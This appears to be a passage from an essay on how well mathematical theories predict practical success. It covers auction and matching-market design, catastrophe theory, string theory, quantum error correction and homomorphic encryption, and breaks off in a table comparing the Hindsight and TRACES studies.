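There is no limit to the mechanisms a designer could consider, because the messages could be anything from a single bid to twenty rounds of haggling. The revelation principle, which several economists proved in the 1970s, narrows the search. In an ordinary auction, for example, two bidders might submit sealed bids, with the winner paying her own bid. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100, each does best to bid half her value. The bidders could instead report their values and have the auctioneer halve them to get the bids. A bidder with a value of $80 would have no reason to report $60, because that would amount to bidding $30 in the original auction, where $40 was already her best bid.

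The same conversion works for any mechanism. If no system of honest reports can produce a certain outcome, no mechanism can, so a designer needn't look for one. But the principle doesn't account for the work of reporting. A bidder for ten licences might have to report 1,023 values, one for each combination.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller without a subsidy, if each knows only their own value for the item and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Suppose the item is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer. Under a version of Vickrey's rule, the buyer pays the seller's reported value, $40, and the seller receives the buyer's, $60. This gives both a reason to report their values honestly, but somebody else has to supply the $20 difference.

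As with channel capacity, designers could then measure how close a rule came to the limit. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible rule achieves about 84 per cent of the gains from trade, because it misses every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than $25.

The theorem showed the risk of giving away public property and relying on resale to get it to whoever values it most. After 1982, the American government did roughly this with mobile telephone licences, which it assigned by lottery. Milgrom describes thousands of speculators entering the lotteries, and years of delay while telephone companies bought licences from the winners. An auction at the start avoids the problem, as long as the government has no private value of its own to conceal.

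### A procedure that medical students had already found

Some of the best early evidence for the theory came from a market that no economist had designed. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) describes how American hospitals competed for interns by hiring them earlier and earlier, until by 1944 they were appointing them two years before the job began. Medical schools stopped this by withholding references until a fixed date. Students with an offer from their third choice then held on to it in the hope of hearing from their second. The organisers responded by shortening the time students had to decide, which was ten days in 1945, but by 1949 the hospitals' association thought even twelve hours was too long.

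In 1950 the medical associations tried out a procedure in which students and hospitals ranked each other and a central office worked out the matches. In the following example, adapted from Roth's, each hospital has one job.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | Lake | Hill | City |
| Cal | City | Hill | Lake |
| City Hospital | Ben | Cal | Ann |
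| Lake Hospital | Ann | Ben | Cal |
| Hill Hospital | Cal | Ben | Ann |

The trial procedure first matched students and hospitals that had ranked each other first, but there were no such pairs in this example. It then matched pairs in which the student had ranked the hospital first and the hospital had ranked the student second, so Ben went to Lake and Cal to City. That left Ann with Hill, her last choice, although she preferred Lake to Hill and Lake preferred her to Ben. If she had falsely ranked Lake first, she would have been matched with it.

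Students noticed the problem and objected. According to The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 2* (2020), a student named Hendren took only a few weeks to gather representatives from more than half of the country's medical schools, and they worked out an alternative. The organisers adopted a new procedure for the 1951–52 match. In its first year, it placed 98 per cent of the 5,681 students who took part, and 84 per cent got their first choice.

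In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, who knew nothing about the medical match, published a procedure now called deferred acceptance. Each hospital makes an offer to its favourite student. Each student keeps the best offer she has received, without yet accepting it, and rejects the rest. Rejected hospitals try the next student on their lists, until there are no more rejections. The result is stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. If a hospital prefers another student to its own, it must already have made her an offer, which she rejected for a better one.

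In the example, City's first offer goes to Ben, Lake's to Ann and Hill's to Cal. No student has two offers, so the procedure stops. If the students apply to the hospitals instead, Ann gets Lake again, but Ben gets Hill and Cal gets City. The first result is the best stable result for the hospitals, and the second is the best stable result for the students.

Roth proved that the American medical match always gives the same result as the version of Gale and Shapley's procedure in which hospitals make the offers. Gale had first heard of the match in 1976, from a physician who attended one of his talks. The theory and the match had been developed independently, so their agreement suggested that Gale and Shapley had identified something that mattered in real markets. But the students had managed without the theory, so the match was weaker evidence that theorists could improve on what practical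 people would do without them.

Roth's better evidence was that the theory revealed facts about the match that its organisers had missed. They told participants that an honest ranking was always the best strategy, but Roth had proved that no stable procedure can guarantee this for everyone. In the example, Ben gets his last choice, City, if he ranks honestly. If he leaves City off his list, City makes an offer to Cal instead. Cal then rejects Hill, and Hill makes an offer to Ben. The theory also helped explain why married couples began leaving the match in the 1970s. When two people need jobs near each other, there may be no stable result.

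### Seven British schemes

This was still an after-the-fact explanation of a single market. Perhaps any central office would have ended the chaos. British hospitals had similar trouble in the 1960s, and regions tried different remedies. Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, compared the seven schemes for which he could find an exact description.

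| Scheme | Stable results? | What happened by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Not always | Abandoned for the last time around 1981 |
| Newcastle, 1967 | Not always | Abandoned in 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Not always | Replaced in 1969 |
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Yes | Still in use |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Yes, with rare exceptions | Still in use |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Not always | Still in use |
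| Cambridge, 1978 | Not always | Still in use |

Survival alone is weak evidence that stability mattered. If stability made no difference, there would still be a two-in-seven chance that both stable schemes would be among the four survivors. The two schemes also weren't independent, because Cardiff had copied Edinburgh.

The failures of the other schemes are more convincing evidence. In Newcastle the computer multiplied the student's ranking of a consultant (a senior doctor) by the consultant's ranking of the student, and made the matches with the lowest products first. A mutual first choice has a product of 1, so a student and a consultant could guarantee a match by privately agreeing to rank each other first. Such deals hurt everyone else. Suppose a consultant's three favourite students have already made private deals, and his fourth choice ranks him fourth. Their product is 16, so he could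 instead be matched with his fifteenth choice if that student ranks him first, which gives a product of 15. The next year he has good reason to make a deal of his own. Shortly before Newcastle gave up, students and consultants listed only a first choice in as many as 80 per cent of cases, using the scheme to register private deals.

Roth had to explain why the London and Cambridge schemes had survived even though they were unstable. Their computers maximised a total score and might break up a mutual first choice, which made private deals less safe. Each scheme also served one small medical school, where refusing a match was "pretty bad form". These explanations are plausible, but Roth came up with them after he knew which schemes had survived. Some stable schemes also failed later. Law firms in Vancouver left one in 1995, and an American dental speciality left another in 1997.

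Edinburgh's second scheme was the first of these that someone deliberately based on the theory. Its author, H. R. A. Townsend, apparently learned of Gale and Shapley's procedure through two British computer scientists and adapted it for students who needed two jobs each. So the procedure was in use seven years after publication, long before most economists took an interest in designing markets.

### Keeping everything constant except the rule

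Newcastle and Edinburgh differed in more than their matching rules. A laboratory allows a cleaner comparison, and Kagel and Roth published one in 2000 in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*. In each session twelve people, mostly students, played six firms and six workers. Half of each group were "high productivity". A match with a high-productivity partner paid about $15, and any other match paid about $5. Each market had three periods, and a match cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. A firm could make only one offer per period, so participants who waited risked being left unmatched.

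After ten such markets, the experimenters replaced the last period with a central match and ran fifteen more. Three sessions used Newcastle's rule and three used deferred acceptance, with identical instructions.

At first both rules reduced early matching by about the same amount, but then the results diverged. Over the last five markets, early matches cost the group an average of $1.74 per market under deferred acceptance, down from $8.14 just before the change, and $6.14 under Newcastle's rule, down from $7.34. Newcastle's rule gave 14 per cent of the high-productivity players a low-productivity partner, compared with 3 per cent under deferred acceptance, so high-productivity players had more reason to match early under Newcastle's rule.

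Six sessions is a small sample, and Kagel and Roth claim to have reproduced the British pattern only where a bad match was expensive compared with an early one. But differences between cities can't explain the experiment's result, which answers the main objection to the British comparison. The experiment also showed how people come to use a successful rule. Some players tried to match early, failed, ended up in the central match and found that it worked.

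The experiment came too late to influence the best-known redesign of a medical match. Roth (1999) describes a crisis of confidence in the American match in the mid-1990s, when people suspected that its algorithm unreasonably favoured employers, and the organisers introduced a new design in 1998. But the experiment required no new technology, and a funder in the 1980s could have paid for a similar one cheaply.

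### New Zealand's bargain prices

Vickrey's auction fared much worse when it was introduced in practice. In 1990 the New Zealand government, on the advice of the consulting firm NERA, used second-price auctions to sell rights to radio spectrum. Milgrom quotes the most embarrassing results from McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994). One company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

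Those two sales were extreme. For the seven national television licences that Milgrom lists, the winning bids total NZ$9.4 million and the prices NZ$2.3 million, so winners paid about a quarter of what they had bid. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) prints all sixteen bids for another lot, which show how a price could be as low as NZ$6. The highest was NZ$307,700 and the next NZ$45,000, but six were NZ$12 or less. If a lot has only one serious bidder and no minimum price, a joke bid can set the price. McAfee, in *Auction Design for the Real World*, attributes the failure to the lack of a minimum price.

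Vickrey's theorem is about honest bidding and giving the item to whoever values it most. It doesn't guarantee the seller a high price, so low prices don't contradict it. Milgrom's more serious complaint is that the government sold nearly identical licences in separate auctions. The Totalisator Agency Board, a betting organisation, bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. Another bidder, BCL, bid on only one and paid NZ$200,000. Nobody could know which licence would attract the least competition, so bidders had to guess, which Vickrey's rule was supposed to prevent. His argument about a single item doesn't cover this case. Auction theory already included a better rule for identical items, under which all seven licences would sell at the highest losing bid.

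Even when a single auction covers all the items, Vickrey's approach has problems. In the general version, each winner pays whatever the others lose because it took part. Suppose two licences are for sale, and a large company wants both or neither and would pay $90 million for the pair. Two small companies want one licence each, and each would pay $100 million. The small companies win and pay nothing, because if either had stayed away, the other would still have won one licence and the large company would still have got nothing. If only one small company had taken part, it would have paid $90 million.

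The rule also invites collusion. Suppose a licence is worth only $20 million to each small company. They lose if they bid honestly, but if both bid $100 million, they win and pay nothing. In *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2001) list joint bidding by losers among the Vickrey auction's weaknesses, along with bidders' limited budgets and the difficulty of working out a value for every combination. These are good reasons not to sell a nation's spectrum this way, but they matter less when the items are cheap and sell constantly. By 2014 many exchanges for display advertising used second-price auctions, and Facebook used the general version.

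### The American spectrum auctions

In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start auctioning spectrum by July 1994. The FCC had never run an auction. Evan Kwerel, the economist in charge of the design, chose a format based largely on proposals from Milgrom and Robert Wilson and from Preston McAfee. Companies bid on all the licences at once, in rounds. After each round the FCC posts the highest bid on each licence, and the next bid must beat it by a set amount, such as 5 or 10 per cent. Bidding stays open on every licence until nobody wants to bid on any of them. Milgrom's activity rule prevents companies from waiting to see what others do. A company that has been bidding for ten licences can't start bidding for eleven late in the auction.

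The simultaneous format was meant to avoid the guessing that had spoiled New Zealand's sale. A company outbid on one of two similar licences for San Francisco could switch to the other, so their prices should stay close. Milgrom reports that the prices did stay close, and that most older formats didn't achieve this. New Zealand switched to simultaneous ascending auctions in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

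The theory was much less helpful when a licence was worth more as part of a set, and it couldn't show whether inexperienced bidders would understand the rules or whether the software would work. Experimenters took on some of these questions in three stages, which Plott (1997) describes in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*. They first tested broad rules while the FCC was still choosing among them, then helped develop the software, and finally used what they had learned to help manage the first auctions. The tests left a lot unsettled. In *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs for the Allocation*, Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1997) drew partly on trials reported to the FCC in 1994, and still saw a "huge gap" between theory, evidence and practice in complex auctions.

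McMillan, who had advised the FCC, called its auction a case study in applying economic theory. The historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah disagrees, arguing that game theory didn't single out one design. Telephone companies hired theorists, who recommended different rules, often ones that suited their employers, and the final design was closer to a settlement among those companies than to a deduction from theorems. He also gives experimenters much of the credit for turning the proposals into an auction that worked.

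Milgrom's own account supports part of this. He says companies hired academics once they saw how complicated the FCC's first proposal was, and that MCI lobbied for a single national licence because it expected to get one cheaply. Milgrom and Wilson were advising Pacific Bell. But arguments for a rule can be good even if a company hired an economist to find them. Anyone could check the case for simultaneous bidding against what had happened in New Zealand.

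Economists also reply that the theory was never meant to be sufficient by itself. Milgrom says that it also needs experiments and practical judgement, and Teytelboym, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Auctions*, emphasise that practical problems and theoretical questions shaped each other. Klemperer (2002), a designer of the British spectrum auction of 2000, concedes more, writing that good auction design is "mostly good elementary economics", such as discouraging collusion and attracting bidders, and that most of the auction literature is of secondary practical importance. Milgrom points out that by the end of 2001 auctions designed by theorists had sold more than $100 billion worth of assets worldwide. This total shows that governments trusted the designs, but much of it reflects what the assets were worth, and other rules might have raised as much.

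Laboratory experiments proved useful for finding problems in auction rules. Bidders in the early American auctions surprised the FCC by suddenly raising their bids far above the minimum and by bidding to punish rivals. According to the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, whose view is reported in Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, such tactics had appeared many times in experiments. When the FCC later developed a version of its auction with bids for packages of licences, it decided to compare the old and new formats in the laboratory. Goeree and Holt (2005) drew up the plan in *Experimental Design Report*.

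## Theories with similar promise that failed or had to wait

Auction designers learned from experiments where a rule would fail. Few people ran comparable tests on the applications of catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became famous in the 1970s. A funder in 1975 could have found much the same evidence for it as for programmes that later succeeded, including a difficult theorem, an eminent founder and a long list of possible uses, most of which came to nothing.

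Other promising programmes had to wait. String theory has gone more than forty years without a direct experimental test. Quantum computing's most famous algorithm dates from 1994, but no machine can yet run it on problems large enough to be useful. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, was first achieved 31 years after it was proposed.

### Catastrophe theory

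The French mathematician René Thom wanted to explain how slow, smooth changes can have sudden effects. A ball resting in a valley, for example, usually shifts a little as a few outside conditions gradually reshape the ground. Occasionally, though, the valley flattens out and vanishes, and the ball rolls into another one. Thom called such a jump a catastrophe.

By Thom's classification theorem, if there are at most four outside conditions, valleys can typically vanish or merge in only seven ways, however many variables it takes to describe the ball's position. More exactly, near such a point a smooth change of coordinates turns any typical landscape into one of seven standard formulas. "Typical" excludes landscapes that the slightest disturbance would turn into a different type. With one condition, the only possibility is the fold, in which a valley meets a hilltop and both disappear. A second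 condition adds the cusp:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

Here x is the ball's position, V is the height of the ground, and a and b are the outside conditions. The ground is level wherever x³ − bx − a = 0, and the ball rests at the level points that are valley bottoms.

Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at Warwick, did the most to spread catastrophe theory. With Carlos Isnard, he used the cusp to model a nation deciding how strongly to act against an enemy, given the threat it faces and the cost of war. In a slightly simplified version, a is the threat minus the cost, b is larger when both are high, and V measures the opposition to a policy x. The government settles on a policy if a small change in either direction would meet more opposition.

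Suppose b is 3 and a rises slowly from −3. Policy stays dovish, with x below zero, until a reaches 2, when x jumps from −1 to 2. If the threat then recedes, the nation keeps fighting as a falls back past 2, until a reaches −2 and x jumps from 1 to −2. If b is −3 instead, there is always just one valley, and x changes smoothly.

This fits the common impression that nations are slow to enter costly wars and slow to leave them. Zeeman also demonstrated the theory with a cardboard disc held by two elastic bands. If you move the free end of one band smoothly, the disc suddenly swings round at the points the theory predicts. By the mid-1970s, Zeeman and others had published similar models of dog attacks, stock-market crashes, prison riots and nerve impulses.

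In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in the journal *Nature*. They accepted the theorem but denied that it supported the models. Thom's result describes a landscape close to one special point, after a change of coordinates that may bend and stretch the axes. It gives no reason to think a nation has such a landscape, or that threat and cost are the two conditions that shape it. The modellers also put numbers on quantities that nobody knew how to measure. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, took the war model as their main example and argued that its catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". Isnard and Zeeman had observed that opinion splits and policy jumps, and had chosen a formula that already had those features.

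Zeeman and other supporters replied that the models were hypotheses for others to test rather than deductions from the theorem, and that catastrophe theory worked well in physics. The first point was a large concession, because the theorem had made the models seem more than guesses. Loren Cobb developed statistical methods for fitting a cusp to data, so that researchers could compare it with simpler models. People were still applying the theory to university budgets and cost accounting in the early 1980s, but by then its reputation in the social sciences had collapsed.

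The point about physics was correct. Light follows paths on which the travel time is stationary, so an optical physicist can write down V from the shape of a lens or a water surface. The bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool are folds, and they meet at cusps. Michael Berry at Bristol was using Thom's theorem in optics by 1976. He and his colleagues later calculated the detailed pattern of light near one of the rarer catastrophes and photographed the same pattern by shining a laser through a drop of water. Critics in 1977 could therefore have separated the good applications from the bad by checking whether the modeller knew V before seeing the jumps. Berry knew it for light and Zeeman knew it for his elastic bands, but nobody knew it for wars or prison riots.

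### String theory

String theorists replace point-like particles with tiny strings, whose different vibrations appear as different particles. Physicists first developed the idea around 1968 as a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, but they came to prefer the theory of quarks. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz found that string theory might instead describe all the forces, including gravity, which physicists had been unable to combine with quantum mechanics. Interest grew quickly after 1984, when Michael Green and Schwarz showed how to remove some inconsistencies.

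A direct test of string theory would need energies several powers of ten higher than any accelerator has reached. The theory also appears to have about 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe. Even so, for many years string theorists wrote most of the top-cited papers in their field, and many were confident they were on the right track. Critics such as the physicist Lee Smolin attributed this to groupthink and career incentives. Dawid, who had trained as a physicist, thought the theorists had good reasons for their confidence that the usual account of scientific method left out, and he set out three of them in 2013.

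The first is that physicists have looked hard for another way to unify all the forces and have not found one. In 2015 Dawid and two colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a failed search for alternatives can make a theory more likely to be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that only string theory fits what we know, and a 50 per cent chance that ten theories do, string theory among them, each equally likely to be right. String theory's chance of being right is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 per cent. Suppose too that if the nine alternatives existed, a search would miss all of them only one time in five. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is just one theory rises to 83 per cent, and string theory's chance of being right rises to 85 per cent.

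The argument depends heavily on how good the search for alternatives was. If the search would have missed them nine times in ten, string theory's chance rises only from 55 to 57 per cent. This makes Smolin's complaint relevant, because a field that puts most of its people to work on one theory isn't searching very hard for others.

Dawid's second argument is that string theory explained things it was not designed to explain. It implies the existence of the graviton, the particle thought to carry gravity, and accounts for the laws of black-hole entropy. His third is that string theory resembles earlier theories in particle physics, which also began as attempts to solve a theoretical problem and later passed experimental tests. This is a base-rate argument, so it must count the failures as well as the successes, including string theory's own first version, as a theory of the strong force, among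 the failures.

Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, replies that all three are better reasons for pursuing string theory than for believing it. If a theory is the only one available, it is worth working on even if it is probably wrong, since the work may fix it or suggest a replacement. A resemblance to successful theories can make research easier by suggesting what to try next. As for unexpected explanations, a theory that explains more can usually be wrong in more ways. In the textbook account, Newton's theory of gravity implies both Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so it can't be more probable than those laws taken together. Physicists still prefer it because they want theories that explain a lot as well as ones that are likely to be true.

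Cabrera also thinks much of the quarrel comes from words like "trust" and "viable", which can mean either that a theory is probably true or that it deserves more work. Smolin conceded that string theory was worth studying and mainly objected to how much attention it got. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, once calculated a 98.5 per cent probability that the theory was right, then dismissed the calculation and wrote that the real point was the fascinating physics left to explore. But the confusion wasn't all verbal, since Dawid explicitly called his arguments reasons to believe at a conference in Munich in 2015.

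If Cabrera is right, a funder still has to decide how many string theorists to fund, and Dawid's arguments help little with that. Evidence from mathematics is more useful. In 1991 string theorists predicted that a certain six-dimensional space contains 317,206,375 curves of a particular kind. Two mathematicians got a different number by conventional methods, then found an error in their computer program and agreed with the physicists. This was a severe test by outsiders, and it gave mathematicians good reason to take the physicists' methods seriously, but it was not evidence that the universe is made of strings.

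### Quantum computing

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of both, called a superposition, and a register of many qubits can be in a superposition of all the numbers it could hold. Measuring the register yields only one of those numbers, so a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement.

Peter Shor, at Bell Labs, found a way to do this for factoring in 1994. To factor 15, one can take a number such as 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and this pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to calculate 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15. For a number of several hundred digits, finding the length of the pattern is the hard part. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders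 for a superposition of all the powers, and interference then reveals how often they repeat. A large enough quantum computer could therefore break RSA.

In December 1995 two laboratories published demonstrations of the first working quantum logic gates, as Physics Today's *Labs Demonstrate Logic Gates for Quantum Computation* reported. The French physicist Serge Haroche, who worked on similar experiments, told Physics Today in March 1996 that he considered a large-scale quantum computer "an impossibility". He gave his reasons that August in an article with Jean-Michel Raimond.

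Any contact with the surroundings disturbs a superposition, and a quantum computation fails if that happens before it finishes. Haroche and Raimond, in *Quantum Computing*, compared how long a qubit survives with how long one gate takes. This ratio, R, must be at least roughly the number of qubits times the number of gates. Factoring a four-bit number takes about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so R must be at least 400,000. The required R grows at least as the cube of the number's length, so for 400 bits it is at least about 4 × 10¹¹. If each gate took a tenth of a millisecond, a qubit would have to survive for more than a year. Faster gates wouldn't help much, because the lasers that drive them also disturb the qubits. Haroche and Raimond calculated that R could never go far above three million for gates driven this way.

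Haroche and Raimond allowed that correcting errors along the way would change the calculation. Shor and others had shown in 1995 and 1996 that this was possible in principle, even though measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. In the simplest scheme, three qubits carry the information of one. The machine measures only whether the first and second agree and whether the second and third agree, which identifies a flipped qubit without revealing the value of any of them. Larger codes correct the other kinds of error. Haroche and Raimond objected that the measurements and corrections would themselves be faulty, and predicted that the method would become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates.

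The threshold theorem, which several groups proved at about this time, answers that objection. Suppose each physical operation fails with probability p, and a code can repair any single failure. An encoded operation then fails only if at least two things go wrong, counting faults in the repair itself. The probability of that is about cp², where c is the number of pairs of faults that do damage. If c is 100 and p is 0.1 per cent, encoding reduces the failure rate to 1 in 10,000. Encoding the encoded qubits again reduces it to 1 in a million, and a third time to 1 in 10 billion. But if p is 2 per cent, the first encoding raises the failure rate to 4 per cent and the second to 16 per cent. The threshold in this example is 1 per cent. If p is below the threshold, a machine can run as long as anyone likes, provided the noise meets the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that faults in distant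 parts of the machine are not too closely linked.

Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, who had built one of the 1995 gates, used an early version of this result in a letter to Physics Today. Shor had told them that an R between 10⁴ and 10⁸ might be enough for a calculation of any length. Their gate had an R of about 10, but they argued that "the pitfalls are technical, not fundamental". The magazine published the letter in November 1996, under the title *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*, with a reply from Haroche and Raimond. They still expected error correction to add too many errors of its own, and said that time would settle the matter, perhaps in a decade.

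Haroche and Wineland shared a Nobel Prize in 2012, long before any machine had clearly shown that larger codes reduce errors. In 2024 a team at Google showed that each step up to a larger code roughly halved the error rate. Potter (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reported that on Quantinuum's Helios machine each step cut errors about twelvefold, to as low as 5 in a million. For operations on pairs of encoded qubits, tested only with smaller codes, the rate was about 7 in 100,000. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, used a different code on the same machine. Their encoded operations failed about a quarter as often as unencoded ones, with no runs discarded. They estimated that valuable calculations become possible at error rates between 1 in a million and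 1 in 100 million.

Complete algorithms are harder to error-correct than single operations. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026), researchers ran encoded algorithms on Quantinuum's machines that performed almost as well as unencoded ones. Two rounds of error correction improved the results, but four could make them worse, as Haroche and Raimond had feared. The problem was the particular code and hardware, since the experiments on single operations had shown that correction could help overall.

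Theorists have meanwhile cut their estimates of how many qubits they would need by a factor of 100,000 in two decades, according to Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The team calculates that about 102,000 qubits made from single atoms could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in 97 days, and that under 14,000 could do it much more slowly. Most of the team work for a company that plans to build such machines. The most advanced processors have at most a few hundred qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) puts the requirement at about 23,000 superconducting qubits and just over three days, but assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never occurs.

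Quantum computers can already do some things that ordinary computers apparently can't, though not useful ones. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew about 1,400 samples from the output of a 76-qubit calculation in under 15 minutes, and estimated that no current method on an ordinary computer could reproduce this. They had to redesign the experiment after other researchers simulated an earlier version in about 159 hours of computing on graphics processors. They also discarded all but about 4 in 10,000 runs because of detected errors, and discarding runs this way would become unworkable for much larger calculations.

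The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) wrote in *Cryptopocalypse* on 1 December that quantum computers do nothing useful and that nobody has used one to factor a number larger than 15. Some experimenters have reported factoring larger numbers, but usually with circuits they had simplified by using the answer. Recht is right about usefulness, and anyone who backed quantum computing in 1996 for the sake of a product has waited thirty years. But the size of the largest factored number is a poor measure of progress, because a machine with an error rate above the threshold can factor almost nothing, while one with a rate well below it can in principle be scaled up to any size. The threshold theorem gave funders a better measure, which is whether larger error-correcting codes make fewer errors, and on that measure the sceptics of 1996 were wrong.

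### Fully homomorphic encryption

In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a computer could process encrypted data without being able to read it. This would let a hospital send encrypted records to an outside company, which would analyse them and return an encrypted answer.

Basic RSA can already do part of this. With the public key from Hellman's example, the message 2 becomes 18 and the message 3 becomes 42. Multiplying 18 by 42 and taking the remainder after dividing by 55 gives 41, which is the encryption of 6. But there is no similar way to add. A scheme that could both add and multiply single bits could do any calculation, because every computer program breaks down into those two operations.

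For thirty years cryptographers could define the goal exactly but didn't know whether it was achievable. The 1978 paper included some candidate schemes, and others broke them within a decade. In 2005 Dan Boneh and two colleagues published a scheme that allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication. Nobody had an existence proof like Ellis's, or a proof that the goal was impossible. In 2001 cryptographers had proved that a related goal was impossible, that of scrambling a program so thoroughly that it reveals nothing except its outputs. That was perhaps mildly encouraging, since it showed that the field could prove such impossibility results.

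Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, found the first solution in 2009. A later, simpler scheme by Gentry and three colleagues shows the idea. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. The scheme encrypts a bit by adding it to a small even number and a multiple of 101, so 1 might become 707 + 6 + 1 = 714, or 505 + 4 + 1 = 510. It decrypts the result by dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. For 714 the remainder is 7, which is odd, so the bit is 1.

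Adding the two encrypted numbers gives 1,224, with a remainder of 12. That is even, so the answer is 0, which is correct for 1 + 1 modulo 2. Multiplying them gives a remainder of 35, which is odd and also correct. But multiplying by 510 once more takes the remainder to 35 × 5 = 175, which is larger than the key. After subtracting 101, it becomes 74. The user reads this as 0, although 1 × 1 × 1 is 1. (Real keys are enormously longer, but the remainders still grow with every multiplication and eventually spoil the result.)

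Decrypting would remove this build-up, but the company doing the work must not have the key. Gentry proposed giving it an encrypted copy of the key. Decryption is a calculation, so the company can carry it out on encrypted data, and the output is a new encryption of the same bit. The new remainder depends only on this step, not on earlier ones. If the scheme can handle its own decryption plus one more operation, it can repeat the process indefinitely. As with quantum error correction, the method works only if the repair introduces less error than it removes. Gentry's main technical problem was to make decryption simple enough for the scheme to handle.

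The first full implementation of homomorphic encryption, in 2010, took up to half an hour to refresh one bit. By 2016 another scheme could do it in under a tenth of a second. In 2024 Apple began using homomorphic encryption to let iPhones look up callers on a server without revealing the numbers, though these calculations were short enough to skip the refreshing step.

In 2008 hardly anyone would have advised a student to write a thesis on this problem. The evidence at the time justified at most a small, patient effort, and one person with a good idea turned out to be enough.

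### Scoring the four cases

The table describes each programme at a date when informed people could still disagree about it. These four are not a fair sample of disappointments either, because people remember them, and no one has written the history of most theories that came to nothing.

Catastrophe theory scores well on these signs in 1977 and fully homomorphic encryption scores badly in 2008, so adding them up would have ranked the two in the wrong order. It mattered more whether the mathematics described the thing people hoped to use. Engineers who accept the threshold theorem can try to build hardware that meets its assumptions, and cryptographers can design a scheme to fit a definition. Zeeman could not change a nation to fit the cusp model, so he needed separate evidence that the model already fit.

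| Case and date | Precise problem | Proved result | Toy demonstration | Outside attack | Success beyond the founders' own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe theory, 1977 | Yes in mathematics, no in most applications | Yes, Thom's classification | Yes, the disc and elastic bands | Yes, and the social models did badly | In optics, but not in social science |
| String theory, 2013 | Partly: unify the forces, but with no agreed test | Yes, on consistency and in mathematics | None in physics | Much criticism, but no feasible direct experiment | In mathematics, but not in physics |
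| Quantum computing, late 1996 | Yes | Yes, Shor's algorithm and early threshold results | Yes, single logic gates | Yes, with an answer in theory but not in hardware | New algorithms on paper only |
| Fully homomorphic encryption, 2008 | Yes | None on whether it was possible | Partial schemes only | Yes, and early candidates broke | None |

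## Counting how often and how fast theory reaches use

A funder can't learn from four well-known cases how often theories with similar signs succeed. In the 1960s two American agencies tried counting instead. Their researchers traced things that already worked back to the research they depended on and recorded its type. One agency credited well under 1 per cent of the contributions to research done purely to extend knowledge, while the other credited about 70 per cent to research without a practical mission.

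### Two counts with opposite answers

The lower figure comes from *Project Hindsight* (1969), a report by the Department of Defense's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, naval mines and a transport aircraft. They looked for science or technology that the designers of the previous model hadn't used, asked the engineers where it came from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the person who had the idea. They called each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an event. With about three months for each system, they documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a longer search would find.

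They classed 91 per cent of the 710 events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all the scientists had been working on a problem that somebody already needed to solve. Only about two events, or 0.3 per cent, came from undirected research, in which scientists follow their own curiosity.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, sponsored the other count, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Its researchers traced the origins of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid). About 70 per cent of the events they identified came from research without a mission, which peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

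| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| What researchers traced | 20 military systems | Five civilian innovations |
| How far back they looked | Usually to 1945, or 1935 for science | As far as the 1850s |
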